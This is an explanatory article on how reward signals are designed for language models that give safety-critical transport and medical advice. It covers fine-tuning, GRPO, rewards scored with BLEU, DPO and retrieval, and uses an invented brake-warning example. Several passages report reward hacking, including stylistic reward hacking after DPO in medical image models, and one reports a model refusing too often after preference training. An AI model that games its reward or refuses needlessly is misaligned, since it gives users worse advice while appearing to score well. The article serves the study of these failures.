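# Reward signals for language models that give advice where safety is at stake

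## How a language model that gives safety advice is trained

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a short word or a fragment of one) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Some organisations now use language models for advice on which people's safety depends. *ExpressMind* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that expressway operators in Shandong, in eastern China, use to draft response plans for traffic accidents. Other developers have built models for aviation trainees, railway engineers and doctors.

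An answer of this kind is an advisory output, which a person reads and may act on. It has to work even though the person may misread it, doubt it or stop halfway. Advisory outputs differ from commands that a machine carries out. The robot planner in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), for example, has to produce plans in a strict action syntax, with no explanation in ordinary language.

Developers usually train advisory models in stages. Pretraining on general text teaches the model language and a broad range of facts. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers from the domain. Some developers add a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that score well. The score comes from a reward signal, which is a number, or a rule for computing one, that represents how good an answer is. Researchers disagree about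 what that number should measure when the answer is advice, and a higher number does not guarantee safer advice.

### What imitation teaches

In medicine, developers often add a step between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this step as continued pretraining on medical text, followed by fine-tuning on worked examples of medical reasoning and then reinforcement learning.

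Wang and colleagues followed the same order for a model about road traffic. They took Qwen-14B, an openly available model, and continued its pretraining on more than 7 million tokens of traffic law, expressway policy and textbooks. They then fine-tuned it on over 870,000 question-and-answer pairs that they had produced with DeepSeek-V3, another language model, which means that much of the text it learned to imitate was machine-written.

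Supervised fine-tuning minimises this quantity:

$$L_{SFT} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the example answer, and π_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to that token given the question and the tokens before it. The smaller the sum, the more likely the model is to produce the example answer.

The loss formula does not account for danger. If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to "stop" where the expert wrote "stop", the loss is the same as if it gives 0.1 to "please" where the expert wrote "please". Researchers have tried weighting the tokens, but many of the schemes that Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) review in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* base the weights on statistics such as the probability the model already gives a token, which has no particular connection with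 harm.

Imitation has a further weakness, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. During fine-tuning the model always continues text written by an expert or a stronger model, but in use it continues its own text. Once it has written something no expert would have written, it is in a situation the training examples never covered, and errors can compound. *AviationLLM* (2025), which describes a question-answering system for aviation training, warns that fine-tuning on too little data can also produce answers that sound plausible but are wrong. The system therefore uses document retrieval and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

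### What a reward can add

Reinforcement learning trains a model to make high-scoring answers likely, rather than the example answers used in fine-tuning. The model writes an answer y to a question x, and training aims to maximise the average reward r(x, y). Jiang and colleagues show that fine-tuning is a special case in which the implied reward is zero for every answer except the one in the training set. A sensible alternative and a lethal one therefore both get zero. A designed reward can score them differently, which is the main argument for adding a reinforcement learning stage.

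Reinforcement learning cannot easily teach something the model never writes, because training can only reinforce answers that appear among the samples. If no sampled answer tells the driver to stop, no reward function can reinforce that advice. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning without good demonstrations beforehand often stalls in harder domains.

Evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a model for mathematical problems, compared many answers to each question from before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. The paper interprets this as evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at producing correct answers it could already produce.

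*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in models that read medical images. The researchers turned twelve image-classification tasks into multiple-choice questions. On images of blood cells, the base model's first answer was right 13% of the time, compared with 76% for a model with extensive medical fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on a task then improved first answers on that task, but little of the gain carried over to other kinds of image. The size of the gain was also limited by the model's starting Pass@16, which is the share of questions where at least one of sixteen sampled answers is right. On a question with four options, sixteen blind guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so a model can have a high Pass@16 without knowing much. Most of the problems in DeepSeekMath cannot be guessed this way, and the results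 there were similar.

*X-Reasoner* (2025) compared several ways of training a model on the same data from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. The model scored 50.5% before training, 57.8% after reinforcement learning alone and 61.9% after fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the score to 64.9%, three points higher than fine-tuning alone. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) offers an explanation for such gains. In its medical case study, reinforcement learning steered the model away from reasoning that contained false facts but did not teach it new facts.

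*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its model first learned single facts through fine-tuning, then learned through reinforcement learning to answer unseen questions that required linking four or five of them. The facts still came from fine-tuning, but the ability to combine them seems to have been new. This ability is relevant because much safety advice requires combining a rule with a situation.

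The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning also handles unfamiliar cases better than fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues changed the rules of a card game and the conditions of a navigation task after training. Models trained with reinforcement learning adapted while fine-tuned models struggled, although fine-tuning still helped by making the output format more consistent. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found a matching difference inside the models, where fine-tuning quickly added specialised internal features and reinforcement learning largely kept the base model's own. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the experiments favouring reinforcement learning differed widely in their conditions (Chu and colleagues, for example, trained without long worked reasoning), and *Debunk the Myth of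 SFT Generalization* reports that plain fine-tuning with suitable data did as well or better. A developer of a road or aviation model should therefore not rely on reinforcement learning to handle incidents missing from the training examples.

### The coach example

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A coach driver types a question to an advisory model. The brake warning light is on, the pedal feels normal, 40 passengers are aboard and 60 km remain. Assume that the operator's manual says to stop when this light comes on. The model writes four answers:

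- **A** lists some checks and says to carry on carefully.
- **B** says to stop at the next safe place, call control and make a set of listed checks.
- **C** says only to ask a professional.
- **D** has the same content as B, but the instruction to stop comes at the end of a long text, and the answer cites a regulation that does not exist.

### GRPO, step by step

Most of the reinforcement learning described so far uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The "policy" is the model being trained. One round of training goes as follows.

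1. **Sample a group.** The model writes G answers to the same question. DeepSeekMath's developers used 64 and Wang and colleagues 16. The coach example has four.
2. **Score each answer.** A program, a trained reward model or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) gives each one a reward r_i.
3. **Compute advantages.** The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

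$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. **Update, with a clip.** Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The clip limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. With a clip range of 0.2, once an update has made a good answer 20% more likely than it was at sampling, raising it further brings no additional gain. For a bad answer the limit is 20% less likely.
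5. **Charge for drift.** A KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before the stage began.

Steps 3 to 5 combine into a single quantity for training to maximise, averaged over questions:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL} \Big]$$

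The ratio ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, ε is the clip range, and β is the weight of the penalty for drift. DeepSeekMath applies the formula token by token and estimates the drift at each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.25, the estimate is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. Both DeepSeekMath and ExpressMind set β to 0.04, which makes the penalty for this token about 0.012.

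Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method, trains an additional network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a prediction, which saves the memory the additional network would need. That network is often as large as the model itself, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per question.

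Suppose a grader marks the four coach answers out of ten. The marks below are placeholders to show the arithmetic. The right-hand columns repeat the arithmetic with a very heavy penalty on answer A because it advises driving on.

| Answer | Mark | Advantage | Mark with heavy penalty on A | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on carefully | 2 | −1.4 | −100 | −1.73 |
| B: stop, call, check | 9 | +1.4 | 9 | +0.63 |
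| C: ask a professional | 5 | −0.2 | 5 | +0.54 |
| D: stop, buried, false citation | 6 | +0.2 | 6 | +0.56 |

When DeepSeekMath scores only the finished answer, it gives every token in that answer the same advantage. D's small positive advantage therefore reinforces the false citation as well as the instruction to stop.

Advantages are also relative to the scores of the other answers. If all four answers told the driver to carry on, and three scored 2.0 while the fourth scored 2.1 for tidier wording, the fourth would get an advantage of +1.73, more than B gets in the table. Training would then push the model towards well-written dangerous advice.

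Dividing by the standard deviation also limits how strongly an answer can be penalized. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed the square root of G − 1 in size, which is 1.73 for four answers and 3.87 for sixteen. Cutting A's mark from 2 to −100 hardly changes A's advantage, but it nearly erases the differences between the advantages of B, C and D. A developer therefore cannot make a dangerous error count fifty times as much as a clumsy one just by putting a large penalty in the reward.

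When all the answers in a group get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *SRPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that nearly half the groups were like this, typically because the model got an easy problem right every time. Kuaishou removed such problems from later rounds. Doing the same for a model that gives advice could remove the common cases that it must keep getting right.

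Wang and colleagues use the KL penalty to limit forgetting and to keep the standard traffic terminology the model learned in fine-tuning. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey of the theory, that such penalties often make training more stable. But the penalty keeps the model near its starting point even if that point is unsafe. If the fine-tuned model tended to tell drivers to carry on, the penalty makes that tendency harder to correct.

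Some developers, including the SRPO and *AgentMath* (2025) teams, drop the penalty on drift from the starting model so that the model can explore more freely. Both teams worked on mathematics (and, with SRPO, code), where a program can check the result. Dropping the penalty is riskier for a model that gives advice and has a looser grader, because drift leaves more room for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the designers wanted to measure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces this fault to training on a stand-in reward, not to the base models.

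### Why advice is hard to reward

These training methods all assume that a reward has already been chosen. For some safety work, a fair reward is easy to write. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small model to label accident reports with codes from a standard list of human factors, such as errors of judgement or skill. Each report already had its correct codes. The model earned 2 points for an exact match, up to 1 for a partial match, 0.25 for correct format and up to 0.5 for reasoning that a judge model approved, and it lost 0.25 for every code that did not exist. Exact matches rose from 4% to 18% on a test set of 100 reports, which is still low, but the meaning of the figure is clear.

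A request for advice seldom has a single correct answer to check against, and several answers may be acceptable. B could put the call to control before the checks or after them, and a reward that compares wording with one model answer would give a lower score to a driver-friendly rewrite. Developers who train models on mathematics avoid this problem by choosing their questions. The SRPO team filtered out ambiguous problems, pure proofs and anything else that was hard to verify, which would have excluded the coach question.

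ExpressMind shows how developers can reward answers to a question that has to stay open-ended. Its reward has three parts. The first rewards four section headings in the right order, from incident description to strategy evaluation. The second rewards expert terms such as "upstream interception", with a deduction for incoherent text so that the model does not simply list them. For the third, another program turns each text into a list of numbers, which are used to measure how close the model's analysis and plan are to the most similar of several past expert cases. This comparison allows for more than one good answer, but it may also treat a plan that says "close the lane" as similar to one that says "leave the lane open", since the rest of their wording can be nearly identical.

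None of the three parts of the reward separately penalizes dangerous instructions. Safety is graded during testing. The grading prompt for short answers calls for severe deductions for safety errors, and a judge model scores accident plans on criteria that include safety compliance. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored between 8 and 9 on safety compliance and on how easily staff could act on the plan, clearly beating the version trained without it. These results are encouraging but limited, because two of the judge's five criteria, the four-part structure and the use of professional terms, were directly rewarded in training, and the scores were based on the written plans alone, without evidence of what happened on any road.

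Errors also differ greatly in how much harm they do. C wastes the driver's time and perhaps leaves 40 people sitting in a moving coach while he looks for someone to ask, but A could kill them. A reward that counts mistakes would treat each as one error, and because of how advantages are calculated, a bigger penalty alone would not restore the difference.

The driver has also not said which brake light is on, whether a second warning is showing, or whether the road ahead goes downhill. B is right under the assumed manual, but the best answer could change with a different manual or a light that only indicates a worn pad. A grader who sees only the question and the reply cannot tell whether B is still right. Asking the driver first might have been better, but a reward for the single best reply gives no credit for a good question unless someone designs it to.

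Finally, harm depends on what the reader does next. In the general theory that Belomestny and colleagues survey, an agent acts, its surroundings change in response, and the rewards that follow count towards the total. When developers train an adviser on single answers, the episode ends at the last token, so the reward scores the text as a proxy for what then happens to the driver and the car. D could score well and still lead to harm, because a grader with time to read to the end finds the correct instruction, whereas a driver glancing at a phone on the hard shoulder may never reach it.

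Developers and researchers have responded to these difficulties in six main ways. Some do without reinforcement learning. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), for example, describes a railway engineering assistant that relies on two rounds of fine-tuning and a document search. A second group learns the reward from experts' preferences between answers, and a third computes it from known answers, rules and simulators. A fourth writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and has a judge model apply it. Others argue that safety errors need their own penalty, separate from general quality, and that refusals and referrals to a qualified person should be scored too. A sixth group proposes rewarding procedure, such as asking which light was on before telling the driver what to do.

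## The case for stopping at supervised training and document retrieval

Coach operators usually set out in a manual what a driver should do when a brake warning light comes on, and road agencies and aviation regulators do the same for much of their own work. An AI adviser in such a field mostly has to find the right passage and put it into words the reader can use, so some developers conclude that it doesn't need reinforcement learning. They fine-tune a model on the language of the field and connect it to the documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds the passages closest to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer.

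Retrieval keeps advice current after a model's training data ends. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) lists outdated knowledge among the problems that retrieval addresses. If the operator changes its rule on brake lights, it can replace a page in the document store, whereas changing a rule the model learned in training means training the model again.

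Retrieval also lets a supervisor trace an answer to its source passage. Answer D in the coach example cites a regulation that does not exist, and a simple program could catch this by searching the document store for the citation.

A model trained only to imitate has no reward to exploit, and nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a false citation. Experts can read the example answers before training starts, which they cannot do with answers the model has yet to write. Few experts, though, would read all 870,000 of ExpressMind's examples. A developer can add safety reminders to the prompt without any training. Training with a reward may also add little, since in the X-Reasoner experiments it added only three points over fine-tuning alone.

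### TrafficSafetyGPT and its scores

Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) trained TrafficSafetyGPT, an early language model for transport advice, by imitation alone. They fine-tuned only the last two layers of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They reasoned that tuning every layer on their small dataset could make the model memorise the examples, and that leaving the other layers unchanged would preserve its general fluency.

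The training data contained 4,000 questions with answers. Of these, 1,689 came from a US guideline that standardises how agencies record crashes, and 311 came from the *Highway Safety Manual*, an American reference work on assessing road safety. ChatGPT generated the other 2,000, using human-labelled items as examples.

Most of the question types are about terminology, such as what counts as a van or which roads count as public. Only one type, called guidance, resembles advice. The sample guidance question is about how to deal with collisions and emergencies. According to its reference answer, drivers should put personal safety first, switch on their hazard lights and report injuries to the Gardaí. The Gardaí are the Irish police, but both of the named manuals are American.

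On guidance questions TrafficSafetyGPT scored 33.24 on a measure called BLEU, against 3.92 for ChatGPT. It also used 50 words where ChatGPT used 123. BLEU, which researchers first devised for machine translation, counts the runs of words that an answer shares with a reference answer:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

Here p_n is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a factor that lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

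Suppose the reference answer for the coach driver is "Never carry on driving when the brake warning light is on". Two invented answers then score as follows.

| Answer | Shared runs of one, two, three and four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry on driving when the brake warning light is on | 10/11, 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 | 89 |
| Stop the coach if you see the brake warning light | 4/10, 3/9, 2/8, 1/7 | 24 |

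The answer that could kill the passengers gets a BLEU score nearly four times as high as the safe one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a correct paraphrase can get a low BLEU score, and that changing one word can give a sentence a totally different meaning while the score stays similar. ROUGE, another common metric, measures how much of the reference's wording an answer recovers. Counting single words, the dangerous answer recovers 91% and the safe one 36%.

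The comparison also put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, because it had no training on the style of the reference answers and its longer replies were bound to contain more words that the references lacked. The paper describes no separate test set, so the fine-tuned model may have been trained on some of the test questions. BERTScore, which uses another model's representations of words to compare their meanings, put the two systems much closer together on guidance, with precision scores of 98.2 and 96.8.

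The sample outputs reveal more than the scores. When asked "What is the consumer vehicle?", TrafficSafetyGPT listed a Nissan Leaf, "a parking lot Fuller hog" and a plastic "bus vault", among other things. It then defined a working vehicle as one designed mainly to carry property, and a consumer vehicle as any other kind. But when asked about a patrol, it invented a third class, the "transport vehicle". Zheng and colleagues warn that the model's safety knowledge should not replace a professional engineer's advice.

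### When researchers check the content

Sheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*, also used overlap scores, but checked what the answers proposed as well. They fine-tuned six open models on 843 plans for managing traffic around roadworks in Wisconsin. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, BLEU rose from 18.7 to 49.6. Yet only 30% of the work-zone measures it proposed appeared in the real plan, and it proposed only 38% of the measures that the real plan contained.

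Some of these mismatches are harmless, since two engineers could reasonably choose different measures for the same site. Others are harder to defend. One real plan called for closing the shoulder and having flaggers direct traffic through a single lane, at a total cost of $2,500. The model's plan called for closing the whole road, at a cost of $50,000 for the closure alone, and described three stages of work that nothing in its input supported.

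The fine-tuned models often missed even standard measures. In the section on managing incidents, two entries (an emergency response plan and coordination with emergency responders) made up 95% of all the measures in the dataset. A rule that always listed both would find nearly all of them, but the models found between 48% and 65%.

Supervised training looks better on tasks with one right answer. For *AviationGPT*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2023) trained models on aviation documents and 150,000 example answers, and added a searchable knowledge base. On 100 airport information messages, one of these models correctly identified the arrival runways 94% of the time and the departure runways 96% of the time, compared with 39% and 50% for an older program of hand-written rules. The researchers did not compare the model with the same model before aviation training, so much of the gain may come from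 the worked examples in the prompt. Extracting runway numbers from a message is also very different from advising a pilot.

### Retrieval for dangerous intersections

Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for retrieval in *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models*, which describes a system that recommends countermeasures for road intersections. They used data from 312 fatal and serious-injury crashes at 115 intersections in two Florida counties.

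Police officers' written accounts of these crashes often contain details that the coded records leave out. A record may show only an angle crash at a traffic light, while the officer wrote that a driver turned left on a flashing yellow arrow and failed to give way. One intersection had five crashes of that kind. The researchers recommended letting drivers turn left there only on their own green arrow. A federal database lists a factor of 0.239 for that change, or about 76% fewer left-turn crashes.

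For a new intersection, the system works in five steps:

1. **Find similar sites.** A program turns the crash accounts and site details into lists of numbers and finds the closest intersections in the training data. A second program ranks them again.
2. **Collect candidates.** The countermeasures recorded for those sites become the list of permitted recommendations.
3. **Add statistics.** The prompt includes each countermeasure's lift, which is how often it accompanies a crash feature divided by how often it occurs overall. It also includes the number of countermeasures that similar cases usually receive.
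4. **Choose.** The language model identifies how the crashes happened, rejects candidates that do not address that cause, and selects from the rest.
5. **Check.** A program deletes any recommendation whose wording is not close enough to an item on the permitted list.

The system used general-purpose language models and supplied the crash data in the prompt. With GPT-4o mini, a small, old model from OpenAI, it recommended an average of 3.91 countermeasures per site. Of these, 3.14 matched the reference list, which averaged 3.86 countermeasures. Precision, the share of recommendations that matched, was 0.82, and recall, the share of the reference list that the system found, was 0.85. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.82. With Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the F1 score was only 0.75.

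The best alternative method, a weighted vote among several approaches, had an F1 score of 0.67. This comparison somewhat favors the retrieval system, because the researchers set each alternative method to list up to five countermeasures. The average site has fewer than four correct ones, so a method that always lists five can hardly exceed a precision of 0.77.

Uddin and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the lift statistics, F1 fell to 0.65. Without guidance on how many countermeasures to name, the system recommended 5.45 per site, which raised recall to 0.93 and cut precision to 0.63. Removing the instructions to reason like an engineer made little difference to F1 (0.80), so most of the performance seems to come from the data and the filters around the model.

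These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own judgement. The researchers compiled the reference lists from two federal sources, using GPT-5.5 to help interpret the crash reports, and did not measure whether any recommendation prevented a crash. Recall also counts each missed countermeasure equally, however many injuries it might have prevented. Because of the permitted list, the system cannot recommend a treatment that no similar site in its data has received.

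Still, an engineer can trace every recommendation to comparable intersections, and the final check removes most fabricated content. Both safeguards depend on a list of acceptable answers, which nobody could write for everything a coach driver might ask.

### Which transport advisers add reinforcement learning

Several recent transport projects have stayed with supervised training, retrieval or both. Sheng and colleagues used only fine-tuning and named retrieval and reinforcement learning as possible next steps. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Customized Generative AI Agent for Transportation Engineering Practice*, continued pretraining six models on the US manual for traffic signs and signals and two federal policy documents, and evaluated them with BLEU and ROUGE. *SafeDriveRAG* (2025) adds retrieval to existing models that read both images and text, drawing on 1.32 million tokens of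 traffic law, driving guides and accident-response manuals. *TransLM* describes a transport adviser with fine-tuning, retrieval and a function for refusing requests. AviationLLM also uses retrieval, but adds preference training.

*Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) uses GRPO, explicitly to improve on imitation. But its model identifies which traffic rule applies to which lane, so a program can score its answers, and drivers don't read them as advice.

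ExpressMind is the clearest example of a model that gives transport advice and has a reinforcement learning stage. Wang and colleagues added the stage because a model without it often failed to connect its analysis of an unfamiliar accident scene to a response and an evaluation of that response. They also kept retrieval to supply traffic conditions and terms that change after training.

The ExpressMind results suggest that imitation is enough for multiple-choice questions on expressway law but not for accident plans. After pretraining and fine-tuning, the model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, though a general Qwen model already managed 97.9%. On accident plans, the version without reinforcement learning performed worst, behind even general models with no expressway training. It scored lower than the reinforced version partly because the judge's criteria overlapped with the reward,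 but that overlap cannot explain why it also trailed the general models.

### The errors that imitation leaves alone

The main objection to stopping here is that imitation never tests the model's own answers. The needless road closure in Wisconsin appeared only when the model wrote a plan by itself, after training had ended, so the training could not correct it.

Imitation training also penalizes minor and dangerous errors similarly, because its loss does not measure harm. BLEU doesn't either, since it scores overlap with reference answers, so a developer who trains by imitation and tests with BLEU may not notice the problem.

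Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right passage and the model follows it. In the coach example, a search might return the page about worn brake pads, or the manual for another vehicle. Even with the right page in the prompt, the model may contradict it, and ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs does not teach it to follow the page.

A developer can deal with some of this without reinforcement learning by collecting the model's bad answers, asking experts to write corrections and fine-tuning again. The model then learns from its mistakes, at least indirectly. But a corrected example shows the model only what to write. To teach it which of its other answers is worst, somebody has to compare or score them.

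## Rewards learned from expert preferences

An experienced coach driver can pick the better of two answers about brakes within seconds, but she would struggle to write a rule that scores every possible answer. Developers who train on preferences therefore show an expert two answers to the same question, record which one the expert prefers, and derive the reward from many such choices.

Relative judgements are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says that comparisons can teach a model what makes one piece of open-ended writing better than another, whereas imitation trains it to copy a single reference. Murphy and Saenz (2026) rely on rewards that a program computes, but they accept in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* that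 good communication and the expression of uncertainty may need human judgement.

### From choices to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a choice between two answers does not supply one. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that can also rank players from the results of their matches. It assumes that every answer y to a question x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

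$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefer one answer, the implied gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

To score answers that no expert has seen, developers train a reward model. They usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, training minimises

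$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. The KL penalty also keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently raters prefer one answer to another, not how much harm either answer could do. If 95% of raters prefer one answer, the gap is 2.9 whether the other answer is dangerous or is the same answer full of spelling mistakes. *ProMedical* (2026) raises this objection for medicine, where a choice between two answers shows neither how strongly the rater preferred one nor how they weighed safety against helpfulness. Some developers respond by training a separate cost model for harm.

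### DPO, without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a best possible solution, which mathematicians can write down exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the frozen reference copy of the model, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

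$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly get the largest updates. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

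DPO is preference training without online reinforcement learning. The preference pairs exist before training begins, and the model writes no new answers during training. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review, classes it as supervised contrastive learning for this reason. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler and more stable training among its advantages. But if DPO teaches the model a new bad habit, raters can't mark it down, because they see no new answers during training.

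### What AviationLLM's pairs taught

*AviationLLM* describes a transport project that used DPO. Under expert guidance, its developers, at Wuhan University and a research centre of China Eastern, compiled 9,740 answers from textbooks, academic literature and aviation regulations. They used these as the preferred answers, and an untuned language model's answers to the same questions as the rejected ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B on the dataset by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO.

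An AI judge from Alibaba compared the two versions on 500 questions. It preferred the DPO model 285 times and the fine-tuned model 192 times, with 23 ties. Excluding ties, DPO won 60% of the comparisons, a lead too large to attribute to chance. But the developers sampled the test questions from the same dataset, and the paper doesn't mention holding any questions back from training, so both models may have been repeating answers they had already seen.

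Aviation training experts also scored 100 answers from each version on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Version | Fluency | Accuracy | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 2.98 | 4.38 | 3.56 |
| DPO | 3.43 | 4.43 | 3.75 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 3.98 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| DPO, with retrieval | 4.25 | 4.83 | 4.63 |

Without retrieval, DPO raised fluency by 0.45 points and accuracy by only 0.05. With retrieval, it raised both by 0.27, so preference training may have helped the model use the retrieved passages. The paper gives no margins of error, and a difference of 0.05 on 100 answers could easily be due to chance. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model improved its accuracy by 0.18, more than DPO did alone.

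The developers assumed that the curated answer in each pair was better, instead of having someone compare the two and choose. The paper describes no check that the untuned model's answer was wrong. The answers probably also differed in length, layout and vocabulary, and a model can reduce the DPO loss on such pairs by learning to sound like an aviation textbook, whether or not it gets more facts right. Experts rated the DPO version's answers as more up to date, which hints at this, because both versions trained on the same material and DPO cannot have given the model newer regulations.

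None of the tests measured safety behaviour. The AI judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, source reliability, structure and timeliness. It had no criterion for whether an answer could endanger a flight or whether the model referred a trainee to an instructor when it should have.

A medical experiment supports the worry about style. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a model to prefer reference answers to its own. The model got better at telling the two apart and began to copy the references' length, but its medical accuracy stalled. They call this stylistic reward hacking. In one case, the original model correctly said that the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs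 looked normal, and explained why. After DPO, it answered only "No", which was wrong.

The researchers also looked at which words the training had rewarded. For each correct chest X-ray report, they recorded which of three models, each trained with a different preference method, gave the most reward to the medical words. The model trained with plain DPO gave them the most reward on 14% of the reports, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

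The Index SLM developers had a related problem with refusals. When they paired human-written refusals with their model's own answers, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. Neither happened when they used refusals that the model had been instructed to write.

### DPO on clinical tasks

The broadest comparison comes from medicine. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and then applied DPO to the best fine-tuned version of each. The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning, and after DPO.

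| Task | Measure | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection in a case description | F1 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer open-ended diagnosis and treatment questions | Correct | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note | 1 to 5 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Decide whether a doctor or an assistant should reply to a patient | F1 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
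| Decide whether a patient's message is urgent | F1 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(For Mistral's 0.52, the paper's results section has 0.58.)

Fine-tuning alone was enough for the infection task, which has a strict definition. DPO clearly improved results on diagnosis questions, summaries and choosing who should reply. Savage and colleagues suggest that wrong examples help a model learn patterns that right examples alone do not reveal. DPO took roughly two to four times as much computing time as fine-tuning.

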